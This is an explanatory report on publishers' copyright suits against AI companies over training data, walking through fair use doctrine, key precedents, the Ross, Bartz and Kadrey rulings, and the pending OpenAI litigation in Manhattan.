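# Publishers' Copyright Claims over AI Training: How Far Unsettled Fair Use Law Holds Them Back

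## How publishers' claims and the fair use defence work

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, train them on very large collections of text, including news articles and books still under copyright. US copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to reproduce it, distribute copies and make new works derived from it. News and book publishers say that AI companies infringed those rights by copying their works without permission or payment. The companies answer that the copying is fair use, a defence that allows some copying without the owner's consent. Congress wrote that defence in general terms and left courts to apply it case by case, so when the dispute began neither side could point to a ruling that settled it.

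### The question in 2023

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By March 2023 publishing executives were meeting through the News Media Alliance, an American trade group, to find out how far AI companies had used their content and what they could do about it, according to Fox Business' *Publishers prepare for showdown with Microsoft, Google over AI tools*. Suits over images and computer code were already under way, but nobody had yet brought a major one over text. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the same story that the company had "done a lot with fair use" and had also struck deals for some content.

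Smith (2023), in *Publishers want billions, not millions, from AI*, reported that by July Barry Diller's media company IAC was close to forming a coalition with other publishers, including The New York Times, News Corp and Axel Springer, which might sue as well as lobby for legislation. Tech companies seemed to be considering payments in the tens of millions of dollars, while the publishers wanted billions. Smith called the legal questions "largely untested" and wrote that publishers were following a Delaware case about an AI company's copying from Westlaw, a legal research service.

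Several of the lawyers reporters consulted thought the publishers would struggle. Rebecca Tushnet, who teaches copyright at Harvard Law School, told the Harvard Gazette in September 2023 that fair use for training data was "pretty clear under current law". She was less sure about what the models produce and who should be responsible for it. Mehtab Khan, a legal scholar also at Harvard, described suing as a gamble in the Columbia Journalism Review's *The news media and AI* (2023), because a publisher that lost might leave behind a ruling that training is fair use, closing off that legal route. A second CJR article, a week later, collected more opinions on the companies' side. Jason Schultz, who directs a technology law clinic at New York University, saw a strong argument that OpenAI's models produce new works and do not hurt the market for the old ones. Sy Damle, a former general counsel of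 the US Copyright Office, had told a House subcommittee that training is fair use in every case, though another former counsel from the office disagreed.

Doubts about copyright suits over AI training persisted after The Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft in December 2023. "I just think they have an uphill battle here," the copyright attorney Ashima Aggarwal said of the authors then suing, in an Associated Press story that Newsday carried in January 2024. There was little case law. Judges had thrown out parts of two earlier suits, one by visual artists and one by the comedian Sarah Silverman, but neither judge had decided whether training was fair use.

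Some lawyers worried more about what would happen if the publishers won. Poritz (2023), in *Generative AI Debate Braces for Post-Warhol Fair Use Impact*, quoted Pamela Samuelson, a copyright professor at Berkeley, who thought copyright was the only existing law that could bring generative AI systems "to their knees". Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor whose clients then included the image-generation company Stability AI, warned in Bloomberg's *Yoda and Harry Potter Chatbots Could Be the Next Big Legal Battle* (2023) that one unfavourable early judgment could halt development across the industry. Both were describing how serious a loss would be, and could still have thought one unlikely.

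### One article, four stages

"Copying" in these cases covers several acts. Judge Sidney Stein, who presides in Manhattan over the Times case and related suits, has divided the making and use of a model into collection, training and output. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), which supports OpenAI's position on training, uses the same division and accepts that each stage may raise its own copyright question. Products that search the web add a fourth stage, retrieval. Suppose a newspaper publishes an investigation on its website.

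In the first stage, collection, a crawler (a program that downloads web pages in bulk) saves the article to a server, and the AI company stores it with millions of others. The company can also use pages that someone else has crawled. Meta and OpenAI reported in research papers that their models learned in large part from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of public websites, as CJR noted. In a 2021 snapshot of that archive, half of the ten largest sources were news outlets. Because the stored file is a complete, word-for-word copy, the publisher can bring the plainest claim in copyright law, infringement of the reproduction right. Some companies also took books from shadow libraries, which are online collections of pirated books, and this raises a further issue. Some newsrooms have also challenged the removal of bylines and copyright notices from the stored copies, which is a separate claim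 under a 1998 statute. The Intercept and two other sites brought that claim in February 2024, as Nieman Lab (2024) reported.

In pretraining, the company makes further copies of the article, converts the text into numbers and feeds them through the model. The model predicts each next piece of text, and the training software adjusts the model's internal values to improve the prediction. Publishers again claim that this copying infringes the reproduction right. According to Clayton Utz's *What the New York Times' copyright infringement case means for AI models*, the Times also alleges that the GPT models have "memorized" its works, so that storing or reproducing a model is itself an act of copying. This second claim matters because a company can delete its working copies after training and keep selling the model, but it could not keep selling the model if that were an infringing copy too.

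At the output stage, a user asks the chatbot about the subject of the investigation and the model writes an answer. If the answer matches passages of the article nearly word for word, known as regurgitation, the publisher can claim an infringing reproduction. A close adaptation may infringe the right to make derivative works. However, the Supreme Court held in *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991) that copyright protects an author's original expression but leaves others free to use the information in it. A chatbot answer that reports the investigation's findings in new words may therefore copy nothing that the newspaper owns. This limit restricts news publishers' claims more than novelists' claims.

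Tushnet asked in 2023 whether the person who typed the prompt or the maker of the tool is responsible for infringing output. OpenAI publicly called regurgitation a "rare bug" and suggested that the Times had either instructed the model to regurgitate or picked its examples from many attempts. The Times also pleaded indirect liability, including a claim that Microsoft controlled and profited from OpenAI's infringement.

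Retrieval, which engineers call retrieval-augmented generation, happens after training. When a user asks about this morning's news, the system fetches an article from the web or a search index and gives the text to the model, which uses it to answer. The News/Media Alliance (2024), the publishers' trade group under its later name, told the Copyright Office that the technique increases accuracy but brings additional risks for publishers. Each fetch makes a new copy of a current article, so a ruling that pretraining is fair use would not settle a claim against retrieval. The answer also reaches readers when they might otherwise have visited the newspaper's own page. The Economist's *Artificial intelligence is reaching behind newspaper paywalls* gave an early example from March 2023, when Microsoft's Bing paraphrased a New York Times recipe for macaroni and cheese that was reserved for subscribers.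 A few months later, users found that ChatGPT's browsing feature would reproduce paywalled articles when given their web addresses. OpenAI switched the feature off and brought back a modified version in September.

### The four factors and the burden of proof

Judges invented fair use, and Congress wrote it into the Copyright Act of 1976. The U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, section 107 of the copyright title, gives examples of purposes that may qualify, among them criticism, teaching, research and news reporting. It then lists four factors for courts to consider:

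1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial;
2. the nature of the work that the user copied;
3. how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect of the use on the potential market for the work, or on its value.

Factors one and four usually decide a case. In 1985 the Supreme Court called the fourth "undoubtedly the single most important". Since 1994 courts have also given great weight, under the first, to whether a use is transformative, meaning that it has a further purpose or different character from the original. The two factors are connected because the more a new use differs in purpose from the original, the less likely people are to accept it as a replacement.

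The second factor rarely matters much, as Communications of the ACM's *Does Using In-Copyright Works as Training Data Infringe?* explains, though it helps a defendant somewhat more when the work is factual than when it is a novel. The third factor would ordinarily count against AI companies because they copy whole articles and books, but courts give this less weight where a transformative purpose reasonably requires the whole work.

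A publisher has to prove that it owns the copyright and that the defendant copied the work. Fair use is an affirmative defence, so the AI company then has to show that its use was fair, and in principle it should lose if the evidence is evenly balanced or missing. In practice, courts often find fair use where the owner only speculates about lost sales. In 2025 one trial judge ruled for Meta largely because the authors suing it had not brought the evidence of market harm that he thought they could have found.

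Congress chose not to define fair use more exactly. The House committee report on the 1976 Act, printed beneath section 107 in the U.S. Code, describes it as an "equitable rule of reason" for which "no generally applicable definition is possible". The committee had "no disposition to freeze the doctrine in the statute", especially during rapid technological change. Courts have therefore been able to apply fair use to video recorders and search engines without new legislation, but a lawyer advising a publisher in 2023 had to reason by analogy from cases about songs, photocopiers and smartphones.

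### Five precedents

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose Music* (1994), a music publisher that co-owned Roy Orbison's 1964 ballad "Oh, Pretty Woman" sued the rap group 2 Live Crew for releasing a parody of it. The appeals court treated the parody as presumptively unfair because the group sold it for profit. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that commercial purpose is only one element of the first fair use factor, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case. The modern test of transformative use comes from this opinion. The Court sent the case back without declaring the parody fair, partly because no one had offered evidence about the market for ordinary rap versions of the song. Because the defendants had to prove fair use, the missing evidence was enough to deny them a win without trial.

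*American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1995) is the publishers' best-known appellate win over copying for research. The American Geophysical Union and eighty-two other publishers sued the oil company because its scientists photocopied journal articles for their files. Texaco had 400 to 500 research scientists, so the parties agreed to test the claim on eight *Journal of Catalysis* articles from the files of one scientist, Donald Chickering, picked at random, according to the opinion on the legal database vLex. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, held that the photocopying was not fair use. It counted lost licensing fees as market harm because publishers already sold photocopying permissions through the Copyright Clearance Center. Understanding AI's *Why The New York Times might win its copyright lawsuit against OpenAI* concludes from the case that a use that is fair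 on a small scale can become unfair when a business scales it up.

AI companies rely most on *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015). Google had scanned more than twenty million books, many of them in copyright, without asking the authors. It let the public search the full text, showed short snippets around the search term, and gave participating libraries digital copies of the books they had supplied. The Second Circuit considered the search function, the snippets and the library copies separately and found each to be fair use. It reasoned that searching books serves a different purpose from reading them, and that the snippets were too fragmentary to be a significant substitute for the books. The Supreme Court let the decision stand in 2016.

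*Google v. Oracle* (2021) arose from Google's copying of about 11,500 lines of code from Java, a programming platform that Oracle owned. Google used the lines in its Android phone system so that programmers who knew Java could use their skills on a new device, and it wrote the rest of the code itself. The Supreme Court held the copying fair, although Google had reproduced the lines exactly and made a great deal of money from Android. The Court also said that courts may consider the public benefits of copying under the fourth factor. How far this reasoning applies to prose is debatable, since the Court stressed that the copied code was functional and further than most programs from the core of copyright.

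The most recent of the five, *Andy Warhol Foundation v. Goldsmith*, was decided in May 2023, when publishers were already weighing their claims. Andy Warhol had based a series of portraits of the musician Prince on a photograph by Lynn Goldsmith, and after his death the foundation licensed one of them to a magazine publisher. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the photograph a new meaning. The Supreme Court held that the first factor still favoured Goldsmith, because both images served substantially the same purpose, as magazine pictures of Prince, and the foundation's licence was commercial. The Court was asked to decide only that factor. Its emphasis on substitution encouraged publishers. That August, Michigan Public's *'New York Times' considers legal action against OpenAI as copyright tensions swirl* (2023) reported that the Times's lawyers believed a chatbot describing news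 events risked replacing the paper's coverage.

The Court in *Warhol* also insisted that judges look at the specific use in dispute, since the same copying can be fair for one purpose but not another. An AI company could therefore win on its use of books for pretraining but lose on retrieval or on how it collected the books.

### How far a ruling reaches and what losing can cost

Many fair use cases end without a trial. Once both sides have gathered their evidence, either can ask for summary judgment, a ruling that a judge may give when no important fact is in real dispute. Fair use suits summary judgment because, as the Supreme Court explained in *Google v. Oracle*, judges decide the final question as a matter of law, even when a jury has to settle the underlying facts. If the parties still dispute an important fact, such as whether a chatbot has drawn readers away from a newspaper, the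 judge should leave it to trial.

How far a ruling reaches depends on which court issues it. Federal trial courts, called district courts, decide the case in front of them and bind no other court. Other judges may find their reasoning persuasive or ignore it. In June 2025, two judges of the same California district court disagreed about pirated books and market harm in the first two rulings on training language models. A federal appeals court binds the district courts in its own circuit, and the Supreme Court binds them all. Judge Stein in New York must therefore follow both *Texaco* and *Authors Guild v. Google*, while a judge in California or Delaware may depart from either. The Justice Department's filing binds no court, so Judge Stein can reject its argument.

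A copyright owner who wins can claim its actual losses plus the infringer's profits, but either may be hard to prove when one article is a tiny part of the training text. The owner can instead claim statutory damages, which require no proof of loss. Under the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Infringement and Remedies*, a court may award between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work, and up to $150,000 if the owner proves wilful infringement. Because damages are counted per work, a company that copied one book fifty times owes a single award. Under the U.S. Code's *Registration as prerequisite to certain remedies for infringement*, owners generally qualify for statutory damages only if they registered the work in time.

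For a million eligible works, statutory damages would range from $750 million to $150 billion, the maximum for wilful infringement. Daniel Gervais, who co-directs the intellectual property programme at Vanderbilt University, told NPR in August 2023 that with millions of works the number becomes "potentially fatal for a company". The maximum is hard to reach because a company that reasonably believed its copying was fair has a good argument that it did not infringe wilfully. The less settled the law, the easier that belief is to defend. The statute also treats all the parts of a compilation as one work, so a defendant can argue that a whole newspaper issue qualifies for one award rather than one per article.

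Besides awarding damages, a judge can issue an injunction against further infringement and order the destruction of infringing copies. NPR reported that OpenAI might have to destroy its training dataset and build another from works it had permission to use. If a court also accepted the Times's claim that the models contain copies of its articles, the judge might also be able to order the models destroyed, though the statute leaves such orders to the judge's discretion.

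## What courts have decided about AI training, and what is pending

Three lawsuits have produced fair use decisions on AI training since 2023, when lawyers advising publishers had almost no rulings to work from. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a federal appeals court held in September 2026 that Ross, a legal research start-up, had no fair use defence for training on a competitor's material. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two California trial judges held in June 2025 that training language models on books was fair use, though the judge in *Kadrey* said he ruled this way only because the authors had brought too little evidence. Little in these decisions fits the news publishers' claims, because none of the cases concerned news articles and Ross's product generated no text of its own.

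### Thomson Reuters v. Ross

Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, the legal research service at issue in the Delaware case that publishers were following in 2023. Nobody owns the text of US court opinions, but Thomson Reuters claims copyright in what its editors add to them. The editors write headnotes, short statements of the points of law in an opinion, and sort them by topic in an index called the Key Number System. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that would answer plain-language legal questions with passages from opinions. It asked to license Westlaw's content, and Thomson Reuters refused because Ross was a competitor.

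Ross then hired a contractor, LegalEase, which wrote about 25,000 training memos. *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (Montgomery-Reeves, 2026), the appeals court's opinion, describes how they worked. Each memo posed a legal question and offered four to six passages from opinions, which the drafters labelled great, good, topical or irrelevant. The drafters used thousands of Westlaw headnotes to write the questions because that was an easy way to frame them. The "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw had linked to the headnote. Ross's system learned from the memos which passages answer which kinds of question. The finished product searched about ten million opinions and showed customers extracts from them, never the headnotes.

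Thomson Reuters sued Ross Intelligence in 2020. In 2023 Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting temporarily as a trial judge, left most of the case for a jury. His opinion for the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* (2023), describes Ross's argument that a single copyright registration covered hundreds of thousands of headnotes, so copying a few thousand was too little to infringe. Bibas thought a jury should decide whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair. On fair use, he wanted the jury to determine whether Ross had built a new kind of research platform or a replacement for Westlaw, and whether Thomson Reuters would ever sell its headnotes as training data.

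The trial never took place. While preparing for it in 2024, the judge studied the material again, decided that his earlier ruling had not gone far enough and invited both sides to file new motions. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Bibas (2025) ruled for Thomson Reuters in February. He now held that choosing which point to draw out of a long opinion takes enough creativity for copyright, and compared the editor to a sculptor who decides what to cut from a block of marble. Thomson Reuters had accused Ross of copying 21,787 headnotes. The judge compared 2,830 of them, one by one, with the memo questions and the opinions, and found the copying of 2,243 so plain that no reasonable jury could disagree. He left the rest for trial.

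Ross's best argument on factor one was that it had copied the headnotes only as an intermediate step. It had turned them into numerical data about how legal words relate to each other, and none of the text reached a customer. Courts had accepted similar arguments about software. In *Sega v. Accolade* (1992), the games company Accolade had copied Sega's code to work out how to make its own games run on Sega's console. Bibas distinguished these cases because they concerned computer code, which mostly serves a function, and because the defendants had to copy the code to reach ideas that copyright does not protect. Ross did not need to copy the headnotes, because it could have written its own questions or paid LegalEase to write them without using headnotes. It had used the headnotes to build a competing research tool, so Bibas found the use commercial and not transformative.

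The judge decided factor two for Ross because headnotes are less creative than a novel. He also decided factor three for Ross because its product showed the public none of Westlaw's text. On factor four, he found harm to the existing market for legal research platforms and to a potential market for data to train legal AI. It did not matter to him whether Thomson Reuters had ever sold such data. Ross had the burden of proof and had not shown that the market did not exist or would not suffer. He cautioned that the case before him involved only non-generative AI.

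As Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* noted, the judge could decide all this without a jury because he saw the remaining disputes as questions of how to apply the law. Matthew Sag, a law professor at Emory University, has long defended this kind of copying. In *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, Sag (2025) objected that Bibas had called factor four the most important, a phrase from 1985, although the Supreme Court has since moved away from ranking the factors. The objection is fair, but it would probably not have saved Ross, which had also lost on factor one.

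The cost of defending the lawsuit had forced Ross to shut down long before this, according to *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a commentary by Authors Alliance, a nonprofit representing authors who want their work widely available.

### The Third Circuit's decision

Bibas had decided only part of the case, so Ross did not yet have an automatic right to appeal. At both parties' request, Bibas certified two questions for early review by the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Delaware, New Jersey and Pennsylvania: whether the headnotes and the Key Number System are original, and whether Ross's use was fair.

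Several groups supported Ross. Practice Source's *ROSS is Boss Says Amicus Filing* reported that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and its allies, including two library associations, argued that copyright in the headnotes was "extraordinarily thin" if it existed at all. Authors Alliance warned that the trial court's reasoning could discourage many activities that fair use has long protected. At the hearing in June 2026, Ross's lawyer relied on the same court's April fair use decision in favour of UpCodes, a website that publishes building codes. According to the Third Circuit (2026) transcript, he told the judges that the ruling against Ross "brings into question the core technology of the AI revolution". Ross also cited a Justice Department statement on AI, but Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reported that Thomson Reuters said the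 statement did not support Ross.

On 29 September 2026 the three judges affirmed Thomson Reuters' win. Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win* called the decision the first US appellate ruling on whether AI training can be fair use. Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the panel that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Ross had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and meant to compete with it. Ross ran advertisements comparing the two services, its executives hoped it would replace Westlaw, and some law firms had switched.

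Markus Brinsa, who writes on AI governance, describes the panel's reasoning in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026). The court accepted that the intermediate step "arguably" made Ross's use slightly different from Westlaw's. But both companies ultimately used the headnotes to help researchers find relevant law, so the court called Ross's use "minimally transformative, at best". Google's book search had a different purpose from the books it scanned and could send readers to buy them, whereas Ross wanted customers to leave Westlaw. Like Bibas, the panel saw none of the necessity that had justified copying software. It said that "ease is not a justification for copying", since Ross could have written its questions from ten million free opinions.

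The panel gave factor two slightly to Ross but disagreed with Bibas on factor three. Ross argued that it had taken only 0.08 per cent of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes. That share matches the roughly 21,800 headnotes in Thomson Reuters's full claim, while the 2,243 in the judgment come to about 0.008 per cent. The panel held that Ross had taken more than it needed, since the opinions were free and Ross had no transformative purpose. It also treated each headnote as a complete work. Ross had won factor three at trial on an argument AI companies often make, that the public never sees the training copies, but lost the factor on appeal.

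On the fourth fair use factor, according to Brinsa, the appeals court relied on Ross having built a substitute in Westlaw's own market. The trial judge, Bibas, had also relied on harm to the potential market for training data. His opinion is therefore more helpful to publishers who want to claim lost licensing fees, but it has less authority. Bibas had also decided that a headnote repeating a court's words exactly can be copyrighted, a question the appeals court left open.

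Three days later, Dave Hansen argued in Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) that the court had got merger wrong and done a disservice to fair use. Merger is the rule that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea, because protecting the words would then give someone control of the idea. A one-sentence statement of a legal rule is an obvious candidate for merger, but Bibas had rejected the defence on the ground that there are many ways to express a point of law. If the appeals court had disagreed with him, Thomson Reuters could have lost on those headnotes before fair use was considered. This matters to news publishers too, because a defendant could make the same argument about the short factual sentences that make up much of what they publish.

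The Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, welcomed the decision, and the title of Madigan (2026), *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, makes its view clear. That view has some merit, because OpenAI, like Ross, says that its model stands between the copied text and the user, and the Third Circuit did not think that this was enough to create a new purpose.

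The facts were unusually bad for Ross, though. Before the hearing, *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* (Jahner, 2026) listed three differences from the suits against Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. Ross's system generated nothing, it used legal summaries that were not very creative, and it competed more directly with the work it copied. Thomson Reuters itself told the appeals court that this was not a generative AI case, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. The judges were careful to say the same, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reported, but copyright lawyers expected litigants to test the reasoning in other AI cases almost immediately. The reasoning seems likely to help publishers most against products that do the publisher's own job, such as a chatbot that answers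 questions about the news by retrieving that morning's articles, and less against a general model that was trained on the same articles but mostly writes emails and code.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

Three book authors, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. To build a large library of books, Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies from shadow libraries, including LibGen, in 2021 and 2022. Later it spent millions of dollars on print books, many of them second-hand, then cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw away the paper. It chose sets of books from the library for training, and it kept the pirated files even after deciding not to train on some of them.

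Judge William Alsup ruled on Anthropic's request for summary judgment on 23 June 2025. He treated the training copies, the scans of purchased books and the pirated library as separate uses, and reached different results for them.

Alsup found the training "exceedingly transformative" and compared it to a person reading widely to learn to write. Factor two favoured the authors because Anthropic had valued the books for their expression. Factor three favoured Anthropic, which needed a lot of text and did not show the copies to the public. On factor four, the authors argued that Claude would produce a flood of competing works. Alsup answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well would also produce competing works, and that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. He also rejected the claim that authors had lost licensing fees because, in his view, the Copyright Act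 gives them no right to a market in licences for training.

The plaintiffs in *Bartz* did not allege that Claude ever gave a user an infringing copy of their books, and Anthropic filtered the model's output to prevent this. The judge said the case would have been different if the outputs had infringed. Publishers whose complaints include examples of a model reproducing their text, as the New York Times's does, can therefore argue that *Bartz* does not cover them.

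Alsup also allowed the scanning, because Anthropic had bought each print book and replaced it with one digital file that was easier to store and search, without giving new copies to anyone else. But he held that Anthropic had no right to build a permanent, general-purpose library from pirated copies just because it would later use some of them for training. Every fair use factor weighed against the company. Buying a copy afterwards would not undo the infringement, though it might reduce the damages.

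The judge in the Anthropic case did not decide whether a company could lawfully download a pirated book, train on it at once and then delete it, because Anthropic had kept its files. He doubted that any defendant could justify this when it could have bought the book. He ordered a trial over the pirated library, but Anthropic settled before it began. No appeals court has reviewed his reasoning on training.

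### Kadrey v. Meta

Two days after *Bartz*, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same district court ruled on a suit by thirteen authors, including Richard Kadrey, Sarah Silverman and Ta-Nehisi Coates. Meta had used their books to train its Llama models. It had talked to publishers about licences, and its staff had discussed spending up to $100 million on them, but it gave up on licensing and downloaded books from shadow libraries instead.

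Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training was highly transformative. He reasoned that people read novels for entertainment or instruction, while Meta used them to build a tool that can edit an email or translate a passage. He found that factor two favored the authors. Factor three favored Meta, he found, because a company with a transformative purpose could reasonably copy whole books.

The judge did not treat the downloading as a separate use. Meta had downloaded the books to train on them, so he judged the downloads by that purpose. The piracy could still have counted against Meta, for instance if its downloads had helped the people who run shadow libraries, but the authors had no evidence of this.

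That left factor four, where the authors claimed mainly two kinds of harm. They said Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but tests designed to extract the text produced no more than about 50 words from any of them. They also said they had lost the chance to sell licences for training. Chhabria called this circular, because any defendant in a fair use case could have paid for permission, and a court that counted the unpaid fee as harm would always find harm.

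The judge thought plaintiffs could often win with a third argument, market dilution, which holds that AI-written books would flood the market and compete with human-written ones. The plaintiffs in this case had barely raised it and had no real evidence for it, while Meta had submitted an expert analysis that found no effect on their sales. On that record he had to rule for Meta. He made clear that the ruling settled little, writing that these plaintiffs "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record". The suit was not a class action, so the result affected only thirteen people, and he expected training on protected works without permission to be unlawful in many cases.

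Judge Chhabria's ruling for Meta is odd because he said that companies like Meta will often lose. The ruling is also a little hard to reconcile with the burden of proof, since Meta had to show that its use was fair. He reasoned that Meta had offered some evidence of no harm and the authors had offered nothing that a jury could weigh against it. The ruling did not resolve a separate claim that Meta had distributed the authors' books to others while downloading them over a file-sharing network.

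### The rulings side by side

The table shows which way each factor pointed. "For" means that it favoured fair use, and so the AI company.

| Ruling and use | Factor one | Factor two | Factor three | Factor four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Ross*, trial court, February 2025: headnotes used to train a search tool | Against | For | For | Against | Not fair |
| *Ross*, Third Circuit, September 2026: the same use | Against | Slightly for | Against | Against | Not fair |
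| *Bartz*, June 2025: training on books | For | Against | For | For | Fair |
| *Bartz*: scanning purchased print books | For | Slightly against | For | Neutral | Fair |
| *Bartz*: keeping a library of pirated books | Against | Against | Against | Against | Not fair |
| *Kadrey*, June 2025: downloading and training on books | For | Against | For | For, for want of evidence | Fair |

In every row, the result follows factor one. The judges in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* readily found that a general-purpose language model has a different purpose from a novel, and the judges in *Ross* found just as readily that one legal research tool has much the same purpose as another. A judge could follow all of these decisions by asking how closely people's use of the AI product resembles their use of the copied work. News is harder to classify than novels or headnotes because a chatbot does many things that a newspaper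 does not, but also answers questions about current events.

The rulings conflict on narrower points, including whether lost licensing fees count as market harm. Bibas counted harm to a potential market for training data, but Alsup and Chhabria refused to. The disagreement depends partly on the first fair use factor, because courts have been reluctant to let owners charge for transformative uses. A judge will probably disregard the lost fees after finding training transformative, and has much more reason to count them otherwise.

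The judges also disagreed about piracy. Alsup treated keeping a pirated library as a separate use and ruled that it was not fair, while Chhabria treated the downloading as part of the training that followed. Under Chhabria's approach, Anthropic would have had a much better argument for its downloads in *Bartz*, at least for the books it trained on.

Chhabria also criticised Alsup, who he thought had brushed aside market harm. He considered the comparison with schoolchildren a bad one because a model lets one person produce competing works at a speed and scale that no class of children could match. The two judges disagree about what the fourth fair use factor covers, and a trial judge elsewhere may side with either.

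Many other rulings in AI copyright suits did not decide fair use. In March 2025, Judge Eumi Lee refused to order Anthropic to stop training on song lyrics while *Concord v. Anthropic* continued, because the music publishers had not shown that they would suffer harm that money could not repair. In November 2025, Judge Colleen McMahon let a group of news and magazine publishers go ahead in *Advance v. Cohere* with a claim that the AI company's summaries were close enough to their articles to infringe. At that stage a judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true, so McMahon decided only that the claim was worth hearing.

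### In re OpenAI

The next major ruling could come from Judge Stein in Manhattan, in *In re OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation*. The case includes the Authors Guild's suit of September 2023, the New York Times's suit of that December and similar suits. In April 2025, a panel of federal judges combined a dozen of them in one court for everything short of trial, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026). Judge Stein therefore has claims over both books and news articles, and could decide them differently.

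The publishers in the case assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). At the statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would total $8.1 billion if every work qualified for its own award, which the defendants would certainly dispute.

In September 2026 the parties asked Stein to decide fair use and related claims without a trial. OpenAI and Microsoft say their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers say the companies made unlicensed copies and used them to build products that compete with the originals. On 6 November Stein approved the filing of 56 amicus briefs, which are arguments from people and organisations outside the case. OpenAI had already quoted 20 supporting briefs in its own papers, including the US government's. Several of those 20 dispute the market dilution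 theory. Stein had not yet taken up the motions as of 11 November, when Hendrix wrote.

Stein could rule partly for each side, finding that training was fair use but that OpenAI's way of collecting books was not, as Alsup did with Anthropic. He could also send factual questions to a jury, such as how often ChatGPT reproduces articles or whether publishers have lost readers to it. Bibas took that approach in 2023, in a much smaller case.

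The Third Circuit's decision in *Ross* does not bind the judge hearing the combined suits in New York, which is in the Second Circuit. Second Circuit precedent requires him to apply that circuit's reading of federal law to all of the suits, including those that began in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

Besides *Texaco* and *Authors Guild v. Google*, the judge in the OpenAI litigation has to follow later Second Circuit decisions such as *Fox News v. TVEyes* (2018). TVEyes recorded television broadcasts around the clock so that its clients could search them and watch clips of up to ten minutes. The court accepted that this was somewhat transformative but held that it was not fair use, because TVEyes was giving clients Fox's programmes and depriving Fox of money it could have earned from them. The decision helps publishers, especially in claims over retrieval, because TVEyes lost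 even though its purpose was partly transformative. OpenAI can answer that TVEyes delivered the actual broadcasts, while a language model usually writes something new.

*Ross*, *Bartz* and *Kadrey* can still influence Stein if he finds them convincing, and outside groups have tried to shape how he reads them. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told him in an October brief that the defendants are wrong to rely on *Kadrey* and *Bartz*. It also argued that AI companies already buy licences for training, so lost licence fees are a real harm, and that the companies' knowing use of pirated copies should weigh heavily against them.

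Sag (2026), filing on the other side, argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* that training is highly transformative and that owners cannot control markets for transformative uses. On piracy, he took a position between Alsup's and Chhabria's. He argued that a company's use of disreputable sources is not a separate use, but that it may matter under factor four, where lawful access to the works can be relevant. If Stein accepted that, the publishers could not win without showing how OpenAI's downloads of pirated books affected the market.

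Whatever Stein decides, the losing side will almost certainly appeal. The Third Circuit ruled on *Ross* more than nineteen months after Bibas did, and a similar delay after a ruling in early 2027 would put the Second Circuit's decision in the second half of 2028. If the Second Circuit accepted an argument the Third Circuit had rejected, the Supreme Court would have more reason to hear a case. But it might see no conflict, since the Second Circuit would be ruling on a chatbot and the Third Circuit ruled on a search engine for lawyers.

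## The case that training on books and news is fair use

The AI companies' best argument starts from the rule in *Feist* that copyright does not protect facts or ideas. On this view, they copy books and articles to learn things the publishers never owned, and they copy whole works because a computer cannot learn from a text without copying it. The two California judges who ruled in June 2025 both found training highly transformative, and the US government now agrees. The argument is much weaker for retrieval, pirated books and models that can reproduce long passages of their training text.

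### Fair learning

Mark Lemley, the Stanford professor who later defended several AI companies, helped give the argument its best-known form before ChatGPT existed. In *Fair Learning*, Lemley and Casey (2021) used the example of a self-driving car developer that copies photographs of stop signs so that its software can learn to recognise the signs. The photographer's copyright covers choices such as lighting and composition, which the developer has no use for, but the developer cannot show the software the sign without copying the photograph. Lemley and Casey thought text generators were similar, because a developer copies people's writing to find out how words usually follow one another and has no particular interest in any one author's turn of phrase.

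A person can learn a book's facts by reading it, and copyright has never given authors a general right to control reading. A computer, however, has to copy the book first. To keep this difference from giving copyright owners control over facts and ideas, Lemley and Casey proposed that courts presume factor one favours fair use when someone copies a work to learn from its unprotected parts. Under their proposal, the copier could win even after copying an entire novel, which would ordinarily count against it under factors two and three. Factor four would change the result only if the copying directly interfered with the work's core market, and missed fees for AI training would not be enough.

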